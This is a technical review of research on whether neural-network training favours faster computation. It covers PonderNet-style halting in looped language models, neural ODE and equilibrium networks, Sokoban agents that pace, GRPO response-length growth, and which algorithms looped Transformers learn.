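PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, treats stopping as a matter of probability. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, describe the method and test versions of it. After iteration t, a small extra layer called a halting head gives the probability λₜ of stopping now, if the network hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is then:

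pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × ... × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

If every λ is 0.5, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Any probability left over goes to the last iteration the network may run. The training loss is:

Σ pₜ Lₜ + β × KL(p ‖ prior)

Lₜ is the loss of the answer at iteration t. The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior that the designer fixes, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. PonderNet uses a geometric prior, in which each iteration's probability is a constant fraction of the previous one's. Wu and colleagues use a fraction of 3/4 and a limit of eight iterations in their experiments, so the prior's mean is about 3.1 iterations.

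We can rewrite the penalty for this prior as:

β × (0.29 × expected number of iterations − entropy of p + a constant)

The first part is a ponder cost. With β at 0.01, each expected iteration adds about 0.0029 to the loss, which is β times 0.29, the logarithm of 4/3. The entropy part rewards the network for spreading its stopping probability over many iterations. A geometric prior is therefore a preference for speed that the designer has written into the loss, so we can't tell from a network that follows it whether training favors speed on its own.

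### Favored iterations get more training

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used a similar loss for Ouro, a family of language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights that run the same layers up to four times. Their prior makes stopping after each loop equally likely, which leaves only the entropy part of the penalty, so the model isn't penalized for using more loops.

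Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term to prevent a feedback effect that would end with the network always stopping at the last loop. Later loops usually have a somewhat lower loss, so training shifts stopping probability toward them. The formula also weights the loss at iteration t by pₜ, so these loops then get more training, which lowers their loss further and shifts still more probability to them.

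The feedback strengthens whichever loop is ahead, and later loops have the advantage only because they have done more computation. Zhu and colleagues write that learned exits in such models tend either to collapse to shallow depths or to overuse long loops. On its own, the entropy term favors equal exit probabilities, which give an average of 2.5 loops out of four, so a network might move away from the last loop even without a bias toward speed.

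In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate that decides when to stop. The gate learns to continue if another loop lowers a token's loss by clearly more than 0.005. This threshold only mildly discourages extra loops. With their settings, a loop that brings no improvement still gets a target probability of about 0.44 for continuing. Wu and colleagues found that the released 2.6-billion-weight model predicts an average of 3.41 loops. If each token stops once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%, the model runs an average of 3.998 of its four loops per token.

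Wu and colleagues also trained their own looped models, with a limit of eight iterations, and used PonderNet's loss for one group. In a model with 140 million weights and a weak prior (β = 0.01), the expected number of iterations rose from about 3.0 to 4.9 after 1,500 training steps and 5.6 after 9,000, even though the prior pulled it toward 3.1 throughout.

The next table gives the loss of these 140-million-weight models when every token runs the same number of iterations. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The last column shows separate models, each trained from the start to run exactly that many iterations.

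| Iterations | Weak prior (β = 0.01) | Strong prior (β = 0.1) | Separate model for each depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.561 | 1.246 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 1.502 | 1.225 | 1.224 |
| 4 | 1.454 | 1.219 | 1.215 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 1.215 | 1.205 |

Increasing the iterations from three to eight lowers the loss by 0.298 under the weak prior, but by only 0.019 for the separate models. Three iterations are therefore nearly enough for this task if training concentrates on them. The model with the weak prior seems to need many more mainly because its early iterations got little training. This fits the feedback effect that Zhu and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the same weighting of the losses.

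The separate models also show why the feedback led to more iterations rather than fewer. Eight iterations work slightly better than three, so later iterations have a real advantage, which the weighting magnifies.

### Predicted and actual stopping times

Another group of models in the same study did not stop early, although their halting heads predicted that they would. Wu and colleagues trained these models on an average of the states from all eight iterations, weighted by their stopping probabilities. Across four model sizes, the halting heads predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 iterations. But when each token stopped once its stopping probabilities added up to 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations.

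The two numbers differ because an average can be low even if the last iteration has a sizable probability. For example, a token could have a 33% chance of stopping after the first iteration and an 18% chance of stopping only at the eighth, which is the last. Its average would be 3.7 iterations, but its cumulative probability of stopping couldn't reach 90% before the last iteration. The prior alone would not have caused this, because a head that matched it exactly would have stopped every token after six iterations.

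Neither number measures how much computation training favors. The model computes all eight states during training whatever the head outputs, and the head only sets each state's weight in the average. A low predicted average therefore means that early states have a lot of weight, but the later ones may still be necessary. When Wu and colleagues had the models use only the last state instead of the average, the loss rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte.

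The stopping rule can also change how long a trained model runs. If each token instead stops at an iteration drawn at random from its stopping probabilities, as in PonderNet, the smallest of these models averages 3.8 iterations per token. Its loss is then about 0.23 bits per byte higher than that of a comparison model that has no halting head and runs for the same number of iterations.

Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to choose which loop's result to read, so choosing an earlier loop saves no computation. Pagadala also compared the gate with a separately trained stopping rule on 8,517 multiple-choice questions, allowing each to lose about one percentage point of accuracy. The separate rule saved more loops than the gate under one method of choosing the stopping thresholds and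 fewer under another.

### Separating the stopping rule from the states

A network might stop late because its stopping rule is poor, or because its early states don't yet contain a good answer. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these causes. They trained small looped Transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations in at most six loops.

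Some networks learned a PonderNet-style gate along with the task. Others had no gate, and the researchers fixed the weight of each loop's loss in advance. After training, these networks stopped according to a simple rule, such as when the top answer's score was far enough above the second-best answer's.

The networks without a gate did much better. When the fixed loss weights favored early loops, they reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 99% with about 1.6. When the same weights served as the prior for a learned gate, networks with a simple gate needed 2.8 loops to reach 95%, those with a more complex gate needed 3.6, and neither kind reached 98%.

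Popescu and colleagues then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates stopped early and kept most of the accuracy on networks trained without a gate, but did no better than the original gates on networks trained with one. The main problem was therefore in the networks' states, which the original gate had shaped by controlling how much training each loop received.

This experiment shows that networks can stop late because of how training weights the losses. The networks that stopped early aren't evidence of a built-in preference for speed, because finding the right answer early lowers the loss. Each of the six loops had its own term in the loss. If all six terms count equally, a network that has the right answer from the second loop onward makes one wrong prediction, while a network that first has it at the fifth loop makes four.

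The same applies to the study's parity networks, which handled strings of up to 40 bits. Those trained without a gate reached at least 99% accuracy in about 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average. Their training rewarded correct answers at every loop, and a stopping rule added after training let the networks stop early and use those answers.

### Indifference and preferences for more steps

Long running times can have several causes. The extra steps may change nothing, so training doesn't favor stopping earlier, or each step may lower the loss a little. Feedback from loss weighting can also make a network need steps that it wouldn't need if it were trained differently. In the experiments above, these causes often act together.

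The language models mostly fit the second and third causes. Pagadala cites a 2026 study by Olszowiec and colleagues, who found that in most of eight looped models, the top prediction for the large majority of generated tokens was already final after the first iteration. Ouro's gate stopped several iterations later. Further iterations may still lower the loss slightly by making the model more confident in the right prediction. Wu and colleagues found that for tokens Ouro's gate would stop after one iteration under a very permissive threshold, running all four would have lowered the average loss from 0.667 to 0.660.

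Varying the ponder cost gives a rough idea of how strong a built-in preference for speed could be. Wu and colleagues trained language models with Adaptive Computation Time at seven values of τ, all with 140 million weights and a limit of eight iterations. These are the results under the strictest stopping threshold:

| τ | Average iterations | Loss, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
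| 0.003 | about 8 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.35 | 1.205 |
| 0.03 | 7.38 | 1.206 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.253 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.255 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.253 |

A τ of 0.01 shortened the runs noticeably, and a τ of 0.1 cut them to about two iterations. At 0.0001, the tokens ran for almost the maximum number of iterations. If a built-in preference for speed works like a ponder cost, it is probably weaker in these models than a τ of 0.01. This is only a rough bound, because the extra iterations were also lowering the loss. The experiment can't show whether training favors short runs over long runs with exactly the same loss.

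Graves, Wu and colleagues, and Popescu and colleagues used a penalty above zero in every run they report with a learned halting unit, so early stopping by these units isn't evidence for a preference for speed.

Even the amount of early stopping can follow from a designer's choice. *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a looped language model without a ponder cost, then adds a penalty that pushes down the lowest 10% of its gate values. A token stops once its gate value is close enough to zero. The finished models use roughly 5% to 10% less computation than similar models without gates, close to the share of gate values that the penalty targets.

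A more direct test would set the ponder cost to zero and exempt the halting unit from weight decay. The loss should be squared error, and the task should have an answer that a few steps can compute exactly, so that further steps can't improve it. Half the networks could start with a halting bias of 1, which gives runs of two steps, and half with a bias of −3, which gives runs of 21. If training favors neither fast nor slow networks, those that have solved the task should show no consistent drift toward shorter or longer runs. If it favors fast ones, the long runs should keep getting shorter after the error has stopped falling, as long as there is a path to shorter runs that doesn't raise the loss. Repeating the experiment with weight decay on the halting unit would show how much of any shortening small weights alone can produce.

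## Cases where training increases computation

Training can change how long a network runs even without a halting unit. Some networks use a solver that runs until it reaches a set accuracy. Agents that play games can take extra moves, and reasoning models can write longer answers. In most of these systems, computation has increased during training.

Training may increase computation because the extra computation earns reward or lowers the loss, or because the training objective accidentally favors longer runs. The amount of computation may also drift because fast and slow solutions score equally well. Only this last case bears directly on a speed prior, which should reduce computation whenever nothing else affects it.

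### Networks that solve a differential equation

A residual network changes its running total by a separate jump in each layer. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the jumps with continuous change:

dh/dt = f(h, t, θ)

Here h is the network's state, t takes the place of depth, and θ are the weights of a small network f. A standard numerical solver starts from the input and follows the equation to a fixed end time. It takes long steps where the path is smooth and short ones where it bends sharply. The weights therefore affect how many times the solver evaluates f, but the training loss has no term for this number.

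Two of these networks can compute the same function with different amounts of computation. Suppose the state is a single number and the network should add 1 to it between t = 0 and t = 1. If dh/dt = 1, the state moves in a straight line, and the solver needs few evaluations. If dh/dt = 1 + 10 cos(20πt), every state still ends 1 higher, but the solver needs more evaluations because it has to follow the state as it swings back and forth ten times.

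Chen and colleagues trained a network of this type on handwritten digits. It reached a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network. The number of evaluations increased throughout training, and they wrote that this was presumably because the model was becoming more complex. They corrected the paper after a 2026 replication, but the error concerned only the evaluations needed to calculate gradients. *SineNet* (2024) reports the same growth in a model of physical systems. In *Neural Differential Equations for Single Image Super-resolution* (2020), a network that sharpens images needed 50 to 80 evaluations by the end of training.

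Part of this growth helps with the task. In *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019), the number of evaluations rose as a network pulled apart a ring of points to separate two classes. In the image-sharpening study, the pictures that needed the most evaluations also benefited most from extra layers in a conventional network.

But some of the extra computation seems unnecessary. In *Learning differential equations that are easy to solve*, Kelly, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out that models with almost the same predictions can follow very different paths. They trained a small network to turn z into z + z³, and its paths were more complicated than the task required. After they added a penalty on the third derivative of the path, the network fitted the same function with fewer evaluations.

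*How to Train Your Neural ODE* (Finlay, Jacobsen et al., 2020) penalized how fast the state moves and how strongly its velocity responds to small changes in the state. With these penalties, image-generating models trained about 2.8 times faster with similar performance, partly because a simpler solver was accurate enough.

These networks often need little computation at the start of training, so the later increase doesn't show that training favors slow solutions. When Finlay and colleagues trained with their penalties, they initially set f to zero, which means the state doesn't move and the solver needs almost no computation. Nearly anything the network then learns will increase the computation. The z + z³ example is more informative, because a faster solution fitted the same function and training without a penalty did not produce it. This is evidence against a strong preference for speed,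 although it comes from one very small network.

### Networks that iterate to an equilibrium

A deep equilibrium network applies the same layer until the state stops changing. It computes its answer from this final state z*, which satisfies z* = f(z*; x), where f is the layer and x is the input.

The weights of an equilibrium layer can also change how much computation it needs without changing its output. For example, the layer f(z; x) = rz + (1 − r)x, with r between 0 and 1, has the equilibrium z* = x for every r, but each iteration multiplies the remaining error by r. Making the error 1,000 times smaller takes 10 iterations if r is 0.5 and 66 if r is 0.9. The loss is the same for both values if the solver runs until it converges. Practical networks use faster solvers than plain iteration, but a layer that depends steeply on its own state can slow those down too.

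In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that the number of evaluations grew during training in all earlier work on these networks, sometimes more than tripling. They interpret this as a tendency to learn "deeper" networks. To counter it, they penalized the layer's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the layer's output depends on the current state.

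The table shows the effects of penalties in both kinds of network. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Lower values are better for both perplexity and bits per dimension.

| Task | Evaluations without penalty | Evaluations with penalty | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient records (Kelly and colleagues) | 281 | 90 | Loss 8% higher |
| Modeling images of digits (Kelly and colleagues) | 149 | 92 | From 1.033 to 1.039 bits per dimension |
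| Language modeling (Bai and colleagues) | 30 | 12 | Perplexity from 24.0 to 24.9 |
| Classifying small photographs (Bai and colleagues) | 17 | 6 | Accuracy from 93.6% to 93.1% |
| Classifying larger photographs (Bai and colleagues) | 30 | 15 | Accuracy from 77.5% to 76.8% |

Performance got slightly worse every time, so the extra evaluations may have helped a little. On the images of digits, the penalty removed 57 evaluations and raised the loss by 0.006, or about 0.0001 per evaluation. If training had a built-in preference for speed much stronger than that, the network trained without the penalty should have ended up closer to the faster solution. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that gradient descent could have reached that solution without the penalty.

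In a smaller experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a network with 200 weights to fit a curve, once without the penalty and twice with it. All three versions learned almost exactly the same function, but the one without the penalty depended more steeply on its own state and took longer to converge. This suggests that training did not select for or against speed, since the loss did not reward a flatter layer.

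Small weights don't reliably make these networks fast. Bai and colleagues found that weight decay generally failed to stabilize equilibrium networks and sometimes made them less stable. But they cite earlier work in which weight decay limited the growth in the number of evaluations in networks based on differential equations.

### A newer network that needs fewer iterations

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, but researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that equilibrium networks need. Sato (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesigned the architecture of an image classifier so that its iterations are guaranteed to converge. This change in architecture made it up to 4.75 times faster, with a small drop in accuracy.

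In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), the number of iterations fell during training without any penalty on steps. In the paper's Attractor Models, an ordinary Transformer produces an initial answer, and a second, usually smaller module refines it until the answer stops changing. The models are trained only to predict the next token. The number of iterations quickly dropped to the minimum and stayed there, while it kept rising in a standard equilibrium network trained for comparison. After training, a model with 140 million weights could skip the refinement and still match or beat a looped model of the same size that ran eight iterations.

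The model's design explains this drop better than a speed prior does, although a speed prior would also predict it. The Transformer always runs in full, and the gradients train it to propose something close to the refined answer. Work therefore moves from the refining module, which uses a variable amount of computation, to the Transformer, which uses a fixed amount. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also calculated gradients through only one application of the refining module, which probably favors proposals that need little refinement.

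Good proposals also lower the loss. In a smaller version of the model, refinement took 8.4 iterations on average when it started from the Transformer's proposal and 14.8 when it started from zero. Perplexity was much lower with the proposal too, at 34.05 compared with 43.87, so the two networks differed in quality as well as speed.

### Sokoban agents that pace

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a recurrent network architecture for such problems. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and studied a version with three layers that run three times per move. The computation per move is fixed, but the network keeps its internal state between moves,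 so it can compute for longer by taking more moves.

The agent lost 0.1 points for each move and 1 point for removing a box from a target. It gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Despite the penalty for moving, it sometimes walked in a cycle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves.

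To test whether the cycles helped the agent plan, the researchers trained simple probes to read its planned box movements from the network's internal state. The plans were worse than usual when a cycle began and improved about 60% faster per step during cycles than at matching times in other episodes.

The researchers then gave the agent free thinking steps, in which the network keeps computing but nothing in the game changes. Six of these at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. They also raised the success rate by 4.7%, an effect first reported in the 2019 study. Success dropped slightly beyond 16 free steps. In another test, the researchers interrupted each cycle just as it was about to begin and replaced it with as many free steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for 30 moves or more. *Interpreting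 Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that plans in every layer of the network improved during free steps.

Pacing can easily be worthwhile. Stepping away and back takes two moves and reduces the score by 0.2 points. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, this raises the expected score if it increases the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than 2 percentage points.

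Taufeeque and colleagues also trained agents that could wait in place, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step. With smaller penalties, the agents waited more and paced less, but the total number of steps spent waiting or pacing stayed about the same or fell slightly. If training favored extra computation regardless of reward, smaller penalties should have increased the total.

Most of the pacing therefore seems to earn reward, though the researchers think a small share of the cycles may be accidental. The result is little evidence for or against a speed prior, because pacing and not pacing lead to different rewards. The cost per move also works like a ponder cost, so even an agent that never paced would not have been evidence for a speed prior.

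### Longer answers in reasoning models

DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training. Longer responses may earn more reward, since each extra token gives the model another forward pass. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the training objective, GRPO, may have caused part of the increase in length.

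For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. It also encourages short right responses more than long ones.

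Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, divides by a constant instead of the response length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this change when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found the division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, a method that predates GRPO.

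Other studies support the argument that wrong responses drive the growth in length. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on right and wrong responses produced longer responses than models trained only on right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favors shorter responses when it trains only on right ones and longer responses when it trains only on wrong ones. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), difficult training questions increase response length until the model can solve most of them.

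It is less clear how much of the growth this explains. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to the gradient. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens.

The balance in GRPO arises because advantages always add up to zero within a group. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each. When right and wrong responses have similar lengths, the two effects should largely cancel. Much of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length could then have another cause, such as longer responses being right more often. Training the same model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO would help separate these causes, since any growth that remains under Dr. GRPO can't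 come from dividing by response length.

Neutral drift would be easiest to look for in training without a length penalty, on questions that the model already answers correctly every time. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does not push them to become longer or shorter. If responses to these questions still became steadily shorter, possible causes would include a preference for speed and training on the other questions, which changes the same weights.

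## Tasks that can be solved by a faster or a slower algorithm

For some tasks, researchers can list the possible algorithms in advance and then look inside a trained network for the intermediate results each one would produce. They look inside because how long a network runs doesn't show which algorithm it has learned. They can then ask whether the network learned the faster algorithm, and whether something other than speed explains why it learned the one it did.

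### Following a chain of hops

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues gave Transformers a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node cycle, a starting node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The network had to name the node that many hops further along. It can make one hop by looking up the link that starts at the current node.

At least three algorithms solve this task. To go 12 hops, a network can follow the links forward 12 times. It can also follow them backward four times, because the nodes form a cycle. Or it can use doubling, which finds where two hops lead from every node, then uses those results to find where four hops lead, and then eight. It then combines a jump of four with a jump of eight to go 12 hops.

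Ordinary Transformers can implement doubling. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that about log k layers are enough to follow k hops in a similar task. The untied Transformers they trained needed about that many layers and learned something close to the construction in the proof.

The table compares hand-built versions of the three algorithms, counting each lookup as one operation.

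| | Forward hops | Shorter way around | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth for 12 hops, in lookups | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Circuit size for 12 hops, in lookups | 12 | 4, plus a comparison | 50 |
| Likely norm in an untied network that handles up to 15 hops | 15 copies of the lookup weights | 8 copies, each able to go both ways | 4 copies |
| Likely norm in a looped network | 1 copy | 1 copy, plus a switch for direction | 1 copy, plus rules for combining jumps |
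| Description length | Shortest | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

Doubling takes many lookups but few weights, because a Transformer layer applies the same weights at every position. A preference for small weights would therefore favor doubling in an untied network, but in a looped network it would slightly favor forward hops.

### Which networks learned the task

Sesodia and colleagues compared looped and untied networks of the same total depth. The main looped network runs a block of four layers eight times and has 3.2 million weights. The untied network has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million weights. A run counts as a success if the network reaches at least 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

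| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 iterations | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

At the highest rate, untied networks failed at every depth from 2 to 32 layers. When the researchers added a loss at three intermediate layers, two of five 32-layer runs succeeded at that rate. Untied networks can therefore represent a solution, but training finds it under fewer conditions, which is a difference in ease of discovery. Tying may not be the whole cause, since the looped networks also received a signal marking each iteration and started with some of their weights at zero. Three of four looped runs still succeeded without the signal.

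In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) conjecture that looping changes the shape of the loss. They suggest that training an ordinary network gets stuck on a flat valley floor after it has learned the simple patterns, while looping creates steeper, more uneven valleys where training keeps making progress. Their small looped model applied its one layer three times and the comparison model applied its layer once, so the extra computation could also explain the difference.

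### Where the intermediate nodes appear

To see how the networks solved the task, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes to identify each node along the route, using the network's state just before the answer. On four-hop questions, the nodes became readable one after another in the looped network, at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16 in one run. In the untied network trained at the lower learning rate, all four nodes after the start became readable only between layers 26 and 30. The nodes also became readable one after another in the looped network at that lower rate, so the learning rate doesn't explain the difference.

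The looped network also uses these intermediate nodes. Partway through one run, the researchers replaced the network's state with the state from another run that had started at a different node. The network then finished the other run's route and gave that run's answer.

Nobody has identified the untied network's algorithm. Its nodes appear late, within a span of about five layers, but this isn't evidence that the algorithm is fast. The network's answer appears much later than the looped network's, and the probes read only one position in the input. Earlier layers could have been working out longer jumps at the positions that hold the links, as doubling would.

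### What looped networks do with spare iterations

If training favored speed, a looped network with more iterations than hops should make several hops per iteration, finish early and then leave its answer alone. Sesodia and colleagues tested this on eight-hop questions with three looped networks, all 32 layers deep in total:

| Layers per iteration | Iterations | Typical pace | Answer readable by |
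|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per iteration | Iteration 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one hop per iteration | Iteration 8 |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per iteration | Iteration 4 |

The network with 16 iterations finished early and then idled, as a preference for speed predicts. However, it also had to answer questions of up to 15 hops, which requires almost one hop per iteration if it goes forward. A network that has learned this pace will have iterations left over on shorter questions, whether or not training favors speed.

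The network with eight iterations is more informative. Two layers were enough for a hop in the 16-iteration network, so a four-layer block should have room for two hops. The eight-iteration network made two hops in one iteration near the end of the route, but otherwise it made about one hop per iteration and used all eight iterations. This counts against a strong preference for speed, although a faster version might have been less accurate or harder to find.

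The researchers also checked which way one of the 16-iteration networks went around the cycle. On 12-hop questions, the probes could read all 12 nodes on the forward route, but none of the three nodes on the backward route reached the threshold for being readable. The network had learned a route three times as long as necessary. Simplicity, parameter norm and ease of discovery all favor the forward route. Going forward needs only one rule for every question, which a looped network can repeat without extra weights. The forward route was also easier to find, because training began with one-hop questions and gradually added longer ones.

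Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found both paces in a single network. They trained a two-layer block to follow eight hops in eight iterations, with a loss only on the final answer. The network advanced mainly one node per iteration on some routes and mainly two on others. When they ran it for up to 16 iterations, it stayed at the answer. The weights could therefore produce the faster pace, but training had not made the network use it on every route.

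### Shortcuts in ordinary Transformers

In state tracking, each input symbol updates a state, and the network must report the state after every symbol. Parity is a simple case with two states, odd and even. A harder case is tracking the order of several objects as they are repeatedly rearranged.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) proves that a Transformer can track any system with finitely many states through T symbols in about log T layers. The Transformer combines neighboring state changes into larger ones, much as the parity tree does. Some systems need only a fixed number of layers. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can count the 1s and the ReLU units can then determine whether the count is odd.

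Tracking the order of three objects also has a solution of fixed depth. Any rearrangement of three objects consists of a rotation and possibly a swap. The network first counts the swaps, then adds up the rotations, reversing the sign of each one that comes after an odd number of swaps.

The table shows what each method takes for 100 rearrangements if the network reports the order after every one.

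| | Step by step | Combining in rounds | Counting (three objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | 99 compositions | 7 compositions | About 2 counts |
| Circuit size | 99 compositions | 573 compositions | 2 running counts |
| Likely norm, untied | 99 copies of the composition weights | 7 copies | 2 counters, with wide layers to handle large counts |
| Likely norm, looped | 1 copy | 1 copy, plus rules for which positions to combine | 2 counters |
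| Description length | Shortest | Slightly longer | Longer, because it uses special facts about three objects |

For longer sequences, extra depth can greatly reduce the size of the network needed. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of elements it combines. It also constructs recurrent networks that combine k elements in k steps and deep networks that do so in about log k layers.

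Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 symbols. On every system, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy. This shows that gradient descent can find fast algorithms, but it doesn't show that gradient descent prefers them, because the step-by-step method doesn't fit into 16 layers.

The shortcuts also failed on sequences that the step-by-step method handles. On parity, the Transformers' accuracy fell when the share of 1s changed or the sequences got longer, while an LSTM, which updates its state once per symbol, stayed at 100%. When Liu and colleagues trained Transformers to output the intermediate states and biased their attention toward recent symbols, they learned the step-by-step method and handled the new sequences too.

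### Two learned ways of tracking rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. To identify which algorithm each model had learned, they probed its internal activity and measured the effects of replacing that activity, then compared the results with what each algorithm would produce. Some models matched the method of combining in rounds. Others first determined whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the correct one among the rest by combining in rounds.

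None of the models matched the step-by-step method, which needs more layers than they had. None used counting alone for three objects either, although counting needs about two rounds instead of seven. A strong preference for low serial depth should have produced the counting method, unless gradient descent can't easily find it. Some models learned half of that method, since they counted swaps.

Both learned methods need the same seven rounds of combining, so serial depth can't explain why a model learned one or the other. Li and colleagues found that the method depended mostly on the architecture and the starting weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually combined in rounds from the start if they had been pretrained on text, and usually counted swaps first if they had not. Changing only the order of the training data could also change which method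 a model learned.

The researchers could also steer which method a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first practiced predicting whether the number of swaps was odd later used swap counting. Models that first learned to predict sequences with recurring topics always learned to combine in rounds without counting swaps. What a model already knew determined which method was easy to find, so ease of discovery explains these results well. The tests are limited, though, because another algorithm could produce the same patterns.

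### Looped networks match the pace to the budget

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped Transformers on similar tasks and measured how many positions in the sequence the network solved per iteration. These are the results for rearrangements of four objects, all from networks of the same size with a two-layer block:

| Iterations allowed for n positions | Median positions solved per iteration |
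|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

The networks solved the task only as fast as their iteration limit required. With 2n iterations, they took two iterations per position, even though the same architecture could learn to solve four positions per iteration. If training favored speed, networks given more iterations than they needed would finish early and leave the rest unused. Instead, across 23 networks, the number of positions solved per iteration rose almost exactly in proportion to the number required to finish within the limit.

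Zhang and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that a faster, equally trainable solution exists under each budget. The faster networks were also less reliable. On sequences of 64 positions, twice the longest training length, networks trained with n iterations typically solved 98% of the sequence, while those trained with n/4 typically solved none of it. The slower solutions may therefore have had a slightly lower training loss.

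Parity was the exception, because networks solved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration however many iterations they had, and left the remaining iterations unused. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention can combine several XORs at once without added complexity, so a slower method would not be any simpler. If so, the networks learned the simplest available step, which happens to be fast on parity.

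Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control of starting training at each solution in turn. They took networks that had learned to solve 2.4 positions per iteration under a tight limit on iterations, and continued training them with n iterations. In all four runs the networks kept their algorithm but slowed to about 1.2 positions per iteration, whereas they should have stayed fast if training favored speed.

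However, the losses were not equal at the start of this second stage. Fast networks often lose correct answers when they run too long. On sequences of 32 positions, one group's accuracy fell from 97% at 16 iterations to 85% at 32. Slowing down was one way to fix this, and learning to keep the correct answer would have been another.

Looped networks could in principle combine rearrangements in rounds, but those that Zhang and colleagues analyzed worked through the sequence from start to finish, even when they had the position information needed to combine in rounds. The researchers conclude that tying the weights changes which algorithm networks learn. Their evidence comes partly from other studies, because they did not identify the algorithm in their own untied networks. Those networks mostly did worse than looped networks with the same number of weights.

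The contrast is consistent with a preference for small weights, since repeated steps add to the parameter norm only in untied networks. A preference for short descriptions would also favor the step-by-step method in looped networks. Both this study and *Inside the Loop* used the same weight decay throughout, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. An obvious next experiment is to repeat the budget comparison without weight decay.

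With the usual training sequence, looped networks never learned to track all 120 rearrangements of five objects. When Zhang and colleagues first trained them to combine just two rearrangements, all ten runs succeeded, and the networks they measured then solved one position per iteration. The networks could always implement this algorithm, but gradient descent found it only when the training sequence changed, so some of the difficulty was unrelated to speed.

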